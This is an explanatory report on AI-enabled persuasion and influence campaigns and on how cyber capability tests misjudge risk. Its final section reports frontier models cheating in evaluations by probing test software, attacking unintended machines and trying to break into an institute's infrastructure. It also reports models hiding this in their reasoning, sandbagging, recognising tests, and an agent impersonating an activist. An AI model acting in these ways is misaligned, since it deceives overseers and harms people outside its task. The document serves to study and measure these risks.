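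Covert persuasion could have failed because people didn't hear the argument or because it didn't convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these two steps "receive" and "accept". Velez and colleagues found problems with both. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. Even this limited exposure overstates how often the subject came up naturally. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service.

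Those who did hear the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. One likely reason is that the covert conversations contained a median of only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing may also have contributed, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group.

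A determined company could push harder, but it would risk losing customers. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't use the kind of training that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. They chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, though, and expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

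The same service was much more persuasive when researchers paid participants to discuss a particular subject with it. In an earlier test, a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

### How many people have to take part

A weak method that reaches everyone can have the same total effect as a strong one that reaches few. The calculation is simple:

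effect on the population = share of people who take part × average effect on each of them

If everyone uses a chatbot that persuades covertly, the population moves by 1 point. Open conversations with a share *u* of the population move it by 21*u* points, so they match the covert effect when *u* = 1/21, or about 4.8%. In a referendum with 10 million voters, either covert persuasion of all of them or open conversations with about 480,000 would gain about 100,000 votes.

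"Everyone" here means everyone who uses the chatbot. The 1-point figure already includes the 40% of users who never heard the argument. If only a quarter of voters used the chatbot, covert persuasion would move the electorate by a quarter of a point, and open conversations with 1.2% of voters would have the same effect.

The break-even share also depends heavily on which measurements go into the formula:

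| Assumption | Covert effect | Open effect | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points | 4.8% |
| Main attitude scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations | 9.4% |
| Covert effect at the top of its range of uncertainty | 3.7 points | 21 points | 17.6% |
| Open effect a month later, if 40% of it remains | 1 point | 8.4 points | 11.9% |

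The estimated effect is 1 point, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. At the lower end, covert persuasion has no effect or backfires, and any number of open conversations would be more effective.

Nobody knows how many people would take part in an open conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. That figure can't be used directly in the formula, because it is a share of conversations and one person may have dozens in a week. People who raise politics themselves also tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade, so the effect on each of them would probably be less than 21 points. An influence operation could start the conversations itself, through fake accounts that message strangers. Its effect would then depend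 on how many people reply and keep talking for ten minutes, which these trials didn't measure.

The formula doesn't account for how long the effect lasts. The 40% in the table is roughly what remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, and in the later study only about 14% remained after five to ten months. A campaign would lose little of its effect if it held its conversations in the last week before a November vote, but might lose most of it if it held them in the spring. A covert campaign can repeat its message, but Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that the effect built up over eight weeks.

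Participants in these trials also heard from only one persuader, but in an election the other side can use the same models. If both sides reached similar voters with equal skill, much of the effect would cancel out. The danger is therefore greater when only one side has the technology or is willing to use it.

The last omission is the step from opinion to action. The 21 points came from survey answers that the researchers counted as votes, but some respondents wouldn't turn out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at getting people to act politically. They therefore gave the AI different instructions in the donation experiment.

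### Simulated campaigns

All these trials put one persuader in front of one person, but Schroeder and colleagues' swarm scenario depends on many accounts that make a view look popular. To study how such accounts might work together, researchers have built simulated social platforms on which AI agents play all the users. Each agent has a profile and a memory, and in every round it sees recommended posts and can post, comment, repost or follow someone.

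Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, a study led from the University of Southern California (USC), used 50 agents. Ten were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of them already leaned towards the campaign's views. The researchers gave the operators no plan for working together, but varied what they knew:

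| What the operators had | Operators' reposts that went to teammates | Original posts with the hashtag | Ordinary users' reposts per operator post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 82% | 42% | 0.75 |
| The goal and their teammates' names | 96% | 47% | 1.02 |
| The goal, the names and regular strategy votes | 94% | 54% | 1.19 |

If the operators had picked accounts to repost at random, only about 18% of their reposts would have gone to teammates. They reposted teammates far more often than that even without knowing who their teammates were, probably because other accounts promoting the same candidate were obvious ones to repost. When they knew their teammates' names, they supported one another almost as closely as when they held meetings. One operator explained a repost by saying that several teammates had already engaged with the message. Each condition ran only three times, but *USC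 Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results.

The coordination was unscripted, but people still chose the candidate, set the goal and created the team. On the scale of autonomy, the operators carried out a campaign that someone else had designed. Their posts were also repetitive, scoring about 0.9 on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users' posts. Unlike the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe, these operators didn't vary their language much, perhaps because the simulation had no penalty for repetition. A real platform could look for such similar posts.

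Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated campaigns are "already technically possible". The experiment supports this for the operators' side of a campaign but is much weaker evidence about the audience. When the operators were better organised, more of the ordinary users reposted their messages, but these users didn't comment more and the audience didn't become more diverse. Orlando and colleagues also point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it.

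Researchers can also rerun a simulation with a different number of fake accounts, which they cannot do with a real election. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 1,000 agents and varied the share of accounts under the operator's control from 0% to 45%. They ran each version five times and measured reach separately from changes in belief.

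The results show why that separation is useful. Operators who boosted an already popular story reached more than 80% of users with few accounts, but had little effect on what users came to believe. Operators who introduced a new story needed about 30% of all accounts to reach that many people. Those who replied to a popular story with a competing one reached most users with only 4% of accounts and reversed the growth in belief. Judged by views alone, the first and third campaigns would have looked about equally dangerous.

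The comparison between strategies is only suggestive, because each dealt with a different topic. The simulation also had no moderators or recommendation system, so it can't predict how far a campaign would spread on a real platform. Buitrago López and colleagues describe the threat they tested as hybrid, because fixed rules governed much of the agents' behaviour and people chose the goals and strategies. The method is mainly useful for testing defences, because a platform could simulate the same campaign with and without a new rule and compare the outcomes.

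### Simulated audiences and real people

The operators in these simulations are the same kind of system that would run a real campaign, so their behaviour is direct evidence of what such systems can do. The audience, however, stands in for people, and when a simulated user "changes its mind", a language model has predicted what a person with that profile would say.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared language models' predictions of opinion change with real people's responses. They had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income, and recorded their opinions before and after. They then gave six models each person's profile and asked them to predict that person's response. The models predicted more frequent but smaller opinion changes than people reported. Most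 also produced too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones, and none could predict which comments people would find convincing.

Five of the six models got the average final opinion about right when they were given each person's real starting opinion. Without it, all six failed, even when they had details such as age and personality. This is a serious problem for simulated campaigns, which often invent the starting opinions and then run for many rounds. Even if a simulation starts with real opinions, its errors can accumulate until the simulated public no longer resembles the real one.

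*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found a similar weakness using arguments from a Reddit forum where people publicly acknowledge the replies that changed their minds. Eight models judged which replies had succeeded and were right only 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People responded better to arguments that introduced something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so agreement among several models would not make a result more reliable.

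These errors could cause a simulation to overstate or understate a campaign's effects. An audience that changes its mind too readily makes propaganda look more persuasive than it is, while an audience with too few extremists could cause researchers to miss the small group that attacks a phone mast. Researchers could avoid the problem by keeping the AI operators and replacing the simulated audience with consenting volunteers on a private copy of a social platform. They could then also test the effects of false consensus, which none of the one-to-one persuasion trials examined.

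## AI in real influence campaigns

The persuasion trials measured opinions before and after a conversation. Investigators of real campaigns rarely have such measurements, so they judge a campaign mainly by how far its material spread. Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 reached little or no real audience. The few that reached the public used radio stations, news outlets and front organisations, and their operators used AI mostly for writing and paperwork.

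### How investigators find and rate a campaign

Social media companies and AI companies see different parts of a campaign. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, looks for accounts that hide who runs them and act together, whatever they post. AI companies can see operators planning and writing, but they cannot see the material once it is posted, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains. The two kinds of company therefore share tips. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator and Meta to a Russian network.

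Small mistakes often expose an operation. Anthropic linked about 70 supposedly independent news sites partly because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an institute, supposedly based in Israel, whose website called Germany's government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages.

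OpenAI and Anthropic compare campaigns using the scale Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Investigators first identify where the operators planted a message, then look for breakouts, in which people outside the operation carry the message into a new community.

| Category | What investigators have to observe | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
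| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it | A false Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
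| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

Nimmo designed the scale because raw numbers are misleading. News outlets reported that 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, but that figure doesn't measure how many people noticed the posts or cared about them. In a more recent case, a YouTube channel with an AI newsreader collected some 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

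The scale measures a campaign's opportunity to influence people, so a high category doesn't prove that the campaign changed anyone's mind. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organised an anti-Muslim protest in Houston and told people to bring firearms. That call put the operation in Category Six, but fewer than a dozen protesters came and nobody was hurt. Similarly, a politician may repeat a campaign's message, and everyone else may reject it. The scale also covers the whole campaign, including the parts that don't involve AI.

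### A service that let Claude decide when to comment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that pushed political messages for clients in several countries. The service ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude helped create a persona with its own political leanings for each account and keep it consistent.

Claude also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real person's post, depending on the client's aims. It wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures. People chose the clients and the political goals, so the service was at the middle level of autonomy, where AI carries out someone else's plan. Within that plan, Claude made many small decisions that a propagandist would once have paid staff to make.

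The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this figure doesn't measure how many people replied or changed their views. None of the content went viral, though the operator wasn't aiming for that and had the personas promote moderate political views over a long period.

The Breakout Scale is poorly suited to this approach. A persona that spends two years earning the trust of a single online group might never rise above Category One, even if the group came to rely on it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic's call for new ways to evaluate campaigns built on relationships, and proposes a framework that also covers conversations between individuals and AI, integration into communities, and information inside AI models. The last of these would matter for the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. If the network mainly targets the software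 that collects training data, the number of human readers gives almost no indication of whether it works.

The service also resembles the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe, since its accounts had lasting identities and were run for the same client. But it had about 100 personas rather than thousands, and Anthropic didn't report that the service tested messages on people and learned from the results.

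### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations that it had disrupted over the previous eight months or so. OpenAI also published several cases, including *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), about accounts that probably originated in China, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The table below uses the companies' own categories. Its autonomy column is a rough judgement based on the workflows they described.

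| Campaign | What AI did | Autonomy | Evidence of a real audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Low | None | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably China | Wrote short comments and drew cartoons | Low | Little or none | 1 |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Low, but automated | Little | 2 |
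| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Built software to profile voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Low | Only the operator's own figures | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories | Low, but automated | None beyond the channels that carried it | 3 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Low | Few views per post; 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
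| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Low | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Supported fake journalists | Unclear | Nearly 100 articles | 4 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | Mostly wrote internal reports | Low | Amplification by a prominent figure, by the scale's definition | 5 |

The Bangladeshi operation was highly automated but not very autonomous. One person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested fixed batches of headlines, made-up stories and image prompts. Another program queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. The operation needed very little supervision, but scripts determined each step and Claude chose little except the content of the stories.

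The ratings are also less consistent than they appear in the table. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it also said it had no evidence that the material had reached a wider audience. A campaign on several platforms without a breakout belongs in Category Two under Nimmo's definition. The count of Category Three campaigns could therefore rise just because companies apply the definition more loosely.

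Publishing more articles did not reliably bring in more readers. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Audience size also varied widely relative to advertising spending in two other campaigns. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found that the Burke Institute's operators spent about $6,400 on advertising and attracted at most 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram, or at least $16 per follower. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 and had more than 184,000 followers, or about 12 cents per follower.

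Both networks used generative AI, so AI alone can't explain the difference. The second network first ran patriotic advertisements with no political content and introduced politics after people had followed its pages. Some of its followers may be fake, and advertising is probably cheaper in the African countries it targeted. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that knowing how to build an audience matters far more than being able to generate text.

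### How the highest-rated campaigns reached people

The operator of the Central African campaign used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for the campaign's own broadcaster, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created in 2017. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator scored staff members' articles and asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

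AI saved this campaign labour, but its audience came from the radio station, which Wagner had created years before Claude existed. Anthropic also found across its cases that most content attracted little or no real engagement, and that material reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the two "false front" campaigns were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. In the Iranian campaign, seven fake Western journalists accounted for nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). When an editor accepts such an article, the campaign gains the publication's readers and reputation, which hundreds of fake accounts might never earn.

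The operators of "Dark Clark", the operation OpenAI rated highest of all, mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The post also says that OpenAI mostly did not see them using it for campaign content. They ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees seem to have written much of its published research.

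The Category Five rating is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do for a propagandist, because the same team might have achieved nearly as much without ChatGPT. Some of the claims about press coverage also come from the operatives, who had reason to exaggerate their success to a superior.

One of Anthropic's cases is more worrying than its Category Two rating suggests. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They told the agent it was now him. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The agent kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session, although a committee approved material.

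This is close to the deceptive relationship that Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative in 2023, except that the operators used existing relationships. The case shows that the method is feasible, but nobody has reported whether the conversations changed anyone's views. Even if they didn't, the operators compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, that could seriously harm those people if the Iranian authorities obtained them.

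### Elections before and after AI became routine

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that generative AI would trick voters. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted Meta's David Agranovich as saying the company was not seeing AI used "in terribly sophisticated ways". In May 2024, Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that none of the five campaigns OpenAI had just exposed rated above Category Two. Simon and Altay later concluded that AI manipulation had not decided any national election that year.

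Some longer-term predictions have been more accurate. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* lists changes that researchers had expected from AI, including more operators, more outsourcing, larger campaigns and greater efficiency. The French agency and the Turkish company are clear examples of outsourcing. By the second half of 2026, Meta could identify generative AI in every covert network it reported on, which it described as a marked change from a year earlier.

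Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news network, used Claude to turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti published them, and other outlets repeated the stories so that they seemed independently confirmed. The former editor also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. Anthropic matched one of Claude's texts to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. That number is small, but it doesn't include people who read the story elsewhere.

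The elections of 2026 offer a few more figures, all from Meta:

- Hungary: a Russian network posed as local media and attacked the opposition Tisza party with AI-generated material. It had about 15,200 followers and spent about $1,400 on advertisements. Meta removed it before the vote.
- Armenia: a network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, supported the Strong Armenia party in the June parliamentary election. It had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram, and used AI to make videos in which its invented people looked the same each time.
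- France: an Israeli company created pages that attacked candidates before the municipal elections. Its whole network, which also targeted at least seven other countries, had about 248,000 followers on Instagram.

Even on generous assumptions, the first of these could have done little through its followers. Hungary has about 9.5 million people, so 15,200 followers are roughly 0.16% of the population. If every follower were a real voter and moved by 21 percentage points, as the volunteers did after an open conversation with a chatbot, national support would shift by about 0.03 points. The operators had also built up some pages with ordinary news and renamed them shortly before the campaign, so many of their followers had not signed up for political content.

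People who don't follow a page can still see its advertisements or hear its claims from a friend, so 0.03 points isn't a strict upper limit. But a network this small could have changed the result only if its stories spread well beyond it, and the Breakout Scale is meant to detect that kind of spread. The election result alone would not show whether the network changed it, because a party can win or lose for many other reasons.

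### Small audiences or unseen successes

Sceptics can read these disclosures as confirmation that AI has increased the supply of propaganda much more than the demand for it. The Kenyan, Chinese and French cases fit that reading well. The exceptions also fit, because their reach came from radio, publishers and human staff. The highest rating among OpenAI's disclosed campaigns rose from Category Two in May 2024 to Category Five in October 2026, but AI played only a modest role in "Dark Clark", so it is a poor example of AI winning over the public.

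Companies also affect these results, because they often stop a campaign before it finds an audience. Anthropic disrupted the French agency's operation early, for example. The measured reach of a campaign stopped early doesn't indicate how many people it would otherwise have reached.

A more basic objection is that disclosed campaigns are only the ones investigators caught. Meta says that detecting suspicious behaviour still works against AI-enabled operations, and that it found the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical clues and links between accounts. But a network that gave off no such signals wouldn't be in the report, so this evidence would look the same even if Meta were missing most networks. AI companies also see only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that operators may use different models for different parts of their work,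 and a group that runs a downloadable model on its own computers doesn't have to show its prompts to anyone.

A Chinese case from February 2026 suggests that much of an influence campaign can be invisible to an AI company. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider effort that OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". OpenAI learned about that effort largely through these editing requests.

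Some campaigns may go undetected, but that is still a weak reason to assume large effects. A campaign can hide its authors much more easily than its message, and a false story that swayed a national electorate would probably have to appear where journalists and pollsters could see it. Small, slow operations inside private groups are much easier to miss, and the available evidence covers them least.

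Outsiders can check platforms' defences without relying on the platforms' reports. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has done this every year since 2019. Its researchers create posts, pay commercial services to promote them with fake engagement, and see whether the platforms detect and remove it. The sixth round found that such manipulation was still widely available. The posts are deliberately non-political, so the researchers can test real platforms without trying to change voters' minds. The test measures how well platforms catch fake engagement, but not how that engagement affects people's opinions.

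Damage to trust is even harder to measure. The Burke Institute presented itself as a community of leading scholars, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong names. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations. Even if nobody believed the articles or the testimony, genuine researchers and witnesses could find it harder to convince people afterwards.

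None of these companies measured trust before and after a campaign. Nimmo explains that the traditional way to measure influence is to poll people repeatedly before, during and after a campaign, but that investigators seldom discover an operation at the start. Before they know which campaigns they will study, researchers could start regularly polling the same people in places that foreign campaigns often target, such as Moldova. They could then compare communities that turn out to have been exposed with similar ones that weren't.

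## Why a test can overstate or understate the threat

A model that fails a test attack may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of computing power, refused to take part or held back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats the attacks a model does complete as a lower limit on its ability. It adds that scores support predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set.

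Tests can also overstate the threat, because a test may be easier than a real attack or a model may cheat. Even an accurate high score doesn't by itself mean a high risk, since attackers may seldom use an ability that is impractical in a real operation. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the consequences. A capability test covers only the first part and some of the second.

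### Conditions that make an attack too easy

Many cyber ranges are easier to attack than a real network in ways that evaluators know about and can often correct:

| Condition | Why it inflates the result | How to detect or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| No active defenders | Nobody stops an intrusion that a security team would have caught | Put a competent team, human or AI, in the network |
| No penalty for alarms | A noisy agent scores as well as a quiet one | Log the alarms and report how far the agent got before the first serious one |
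| Access in advance | The agent skips the break-in | Test entry from the internet separately |
| Safeguards off | Users of the public model would face filters | Run the test with safeguards on as well as off |
| Planted flaws | A route to the target is certain to exist | Include networks with no planted route |
| Old flaws | The model may have read about them in training | Use flaws that became public after its training |

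Alarms are the easiest of these to correct for, because evaluators can log them without changing the test. In a hypothetical 32-step attack, each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that leads defenders to end the attack. Only 19% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded would finish (0.95³²), so a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. This correction could be too large, since an agent that expected defenders might take more care to avoid alarms. But some correction is clearly necessary for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at all of Irregular's simulated network attacks but scored only 52% on evasion.

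The age of the flaws can make an even larger difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version containing only flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a post on the company noze's blog. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. The 39% score is probably the better guide for a company that installs updates promptly, while the 100% score is more relevant to a water utility with ten-year-old equipment.

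### Cheating that counts as success

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, and probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer.

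The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

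These rates put a rough upper limit on how much a score could be inflated. If every detected attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded and counted as a pass, its overall success rate would have been at most 12.6 percentage points too high. The error could be much larger on the hardest tasks, where honest successes are rare and a few false ones could make up most of the total.

AISI detected the attempts with a language model that read the full record of each run. It checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but the monitor may still have missed some attempts, so the rates are minimums. Staff also read the records behind AISI's published results and know of no case in which successful cheating inflated them. This suggests that crude cheating did not inflate the results, but cheating that deceived both the monitor and the staff could have gone unnoticed.

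Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this checking. Models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The checking slows down evaluations, and cheating can make a result unusable. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

Some cheating is still evidence of hacking ability, because real attackers don't follow an evaluator's rules. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to break into AISI's own test infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. The model should get no credit for the original task, but the attempt shows initiative that would be useful in a real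 attack. Finding a published solution shows much less, because an attacker targeting a particular water company would have no published solution to find.

### How a spending limit hides ability

Evaluators limit how much computing power an agent can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. The limit made little difference when models soon got stuck and extra tokens were wasted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this changed with the models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that these models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

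Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens. A low score can therefore greatly understate a model's ability, but revealing the rest soon requires very large token budgets.

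The effect of the token budget is clearest in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For an 80% success rate, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) puts the leading models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. An evaluator could therefore judge the same model to be a minor assistant or a serious attacker, depending on the token budget.

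The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models gain more from extra computing power, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months.

The 14-hour figure is rough, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task in the suite. AISI also said in May that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a time horizon.

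Token budgets matter most for long tasks, which need more tokens. In AISI's data, agents need thousands of tokens for work that a person finishes in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A small budget therefore cuts off the sustained operations that an attack on infrastructure would require but barely affects short puzzles.

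Evaluators can address this by testing at several budgets and reporting the success rate at each. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator knows that the score is too low. Testing at several budgets is affordable for many tasks, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. Evaluators can also report the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, $10 runs that succeed 5% of the time cost $200 per success, and so do $60 runs that succeed 30% of the time. An attacker with many possible targets might find both equally useful.

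### Refusals, holding back and recognising a test

Evaluators also choose the software that runs the agent, including tools that help it keep track of earlier work. AISI uses simple software for its time-horizon estimates, and acknowledges that this lowers success rates. Attackers can spend months improving theirs. Evaluators can measure how much the software affects results by running the same model with several kinds.

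A refusal looks like a failure in a table of results, as may have happened in Frenos' tests of industrial attack plans. Evaluators can count refusals separately or ask the developer for a version without safeguards. Bugs in the test software can also cause failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* recommends reading the records of runs, partly to catch such bugs, because a pass rate alone doesn't show how a model succeeded or why it failed.

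Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect because it can look like an honest failure. A model might underperform if it had worked out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. AISI has tried ten detection methods in an auditing game, an exercise in which one team hides a behaviour in some models and another team tries to identify those models. One warning sign would be a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. The cheating results suggest that asking the model whether it held back would not be enough. Sandbagging can't explain a perfect score, so it is a concern only when a model falls short of one.

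A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it recognises the test, and small clues may be enough. In an experiment in April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an environment with almost no access to outside networks. The agent identified AISI from traces in the network settings, and also worked out the operator's full name and part of the institute's research history. AISI had asked it to explore its surroundings, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover but not how often it would look without being asked.

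If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can overstate or understate the threat. The model might hide its ability, or behave better than it would towards a real company. It might also attack more freely because it believes that nobody will get hurt. Claude Mythos 5 often used this justification when attacking real people. Evaluators can remove obvious signs of a test and compare runs with more or fewer clues. If the model's behaviour changes with the clues, the ordinary result can't be carried over to real use.

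### What ten attempts can establish

Chance can push a result in either direction, especially when each run is expensive. In AISI's May tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A standard way to find the true success rates compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.3), *n* is the number of attempts (10) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%, the range mentioned earlier for Cooling Tower.

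That uncertainty matters more to an evaluator comparing two models than to a defender. Even if the true rate were only 11%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators sometimes report this figure as pass@*k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It is a fair measure of the threat if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, but it overstates the threat if the first failure alerts the defenders.

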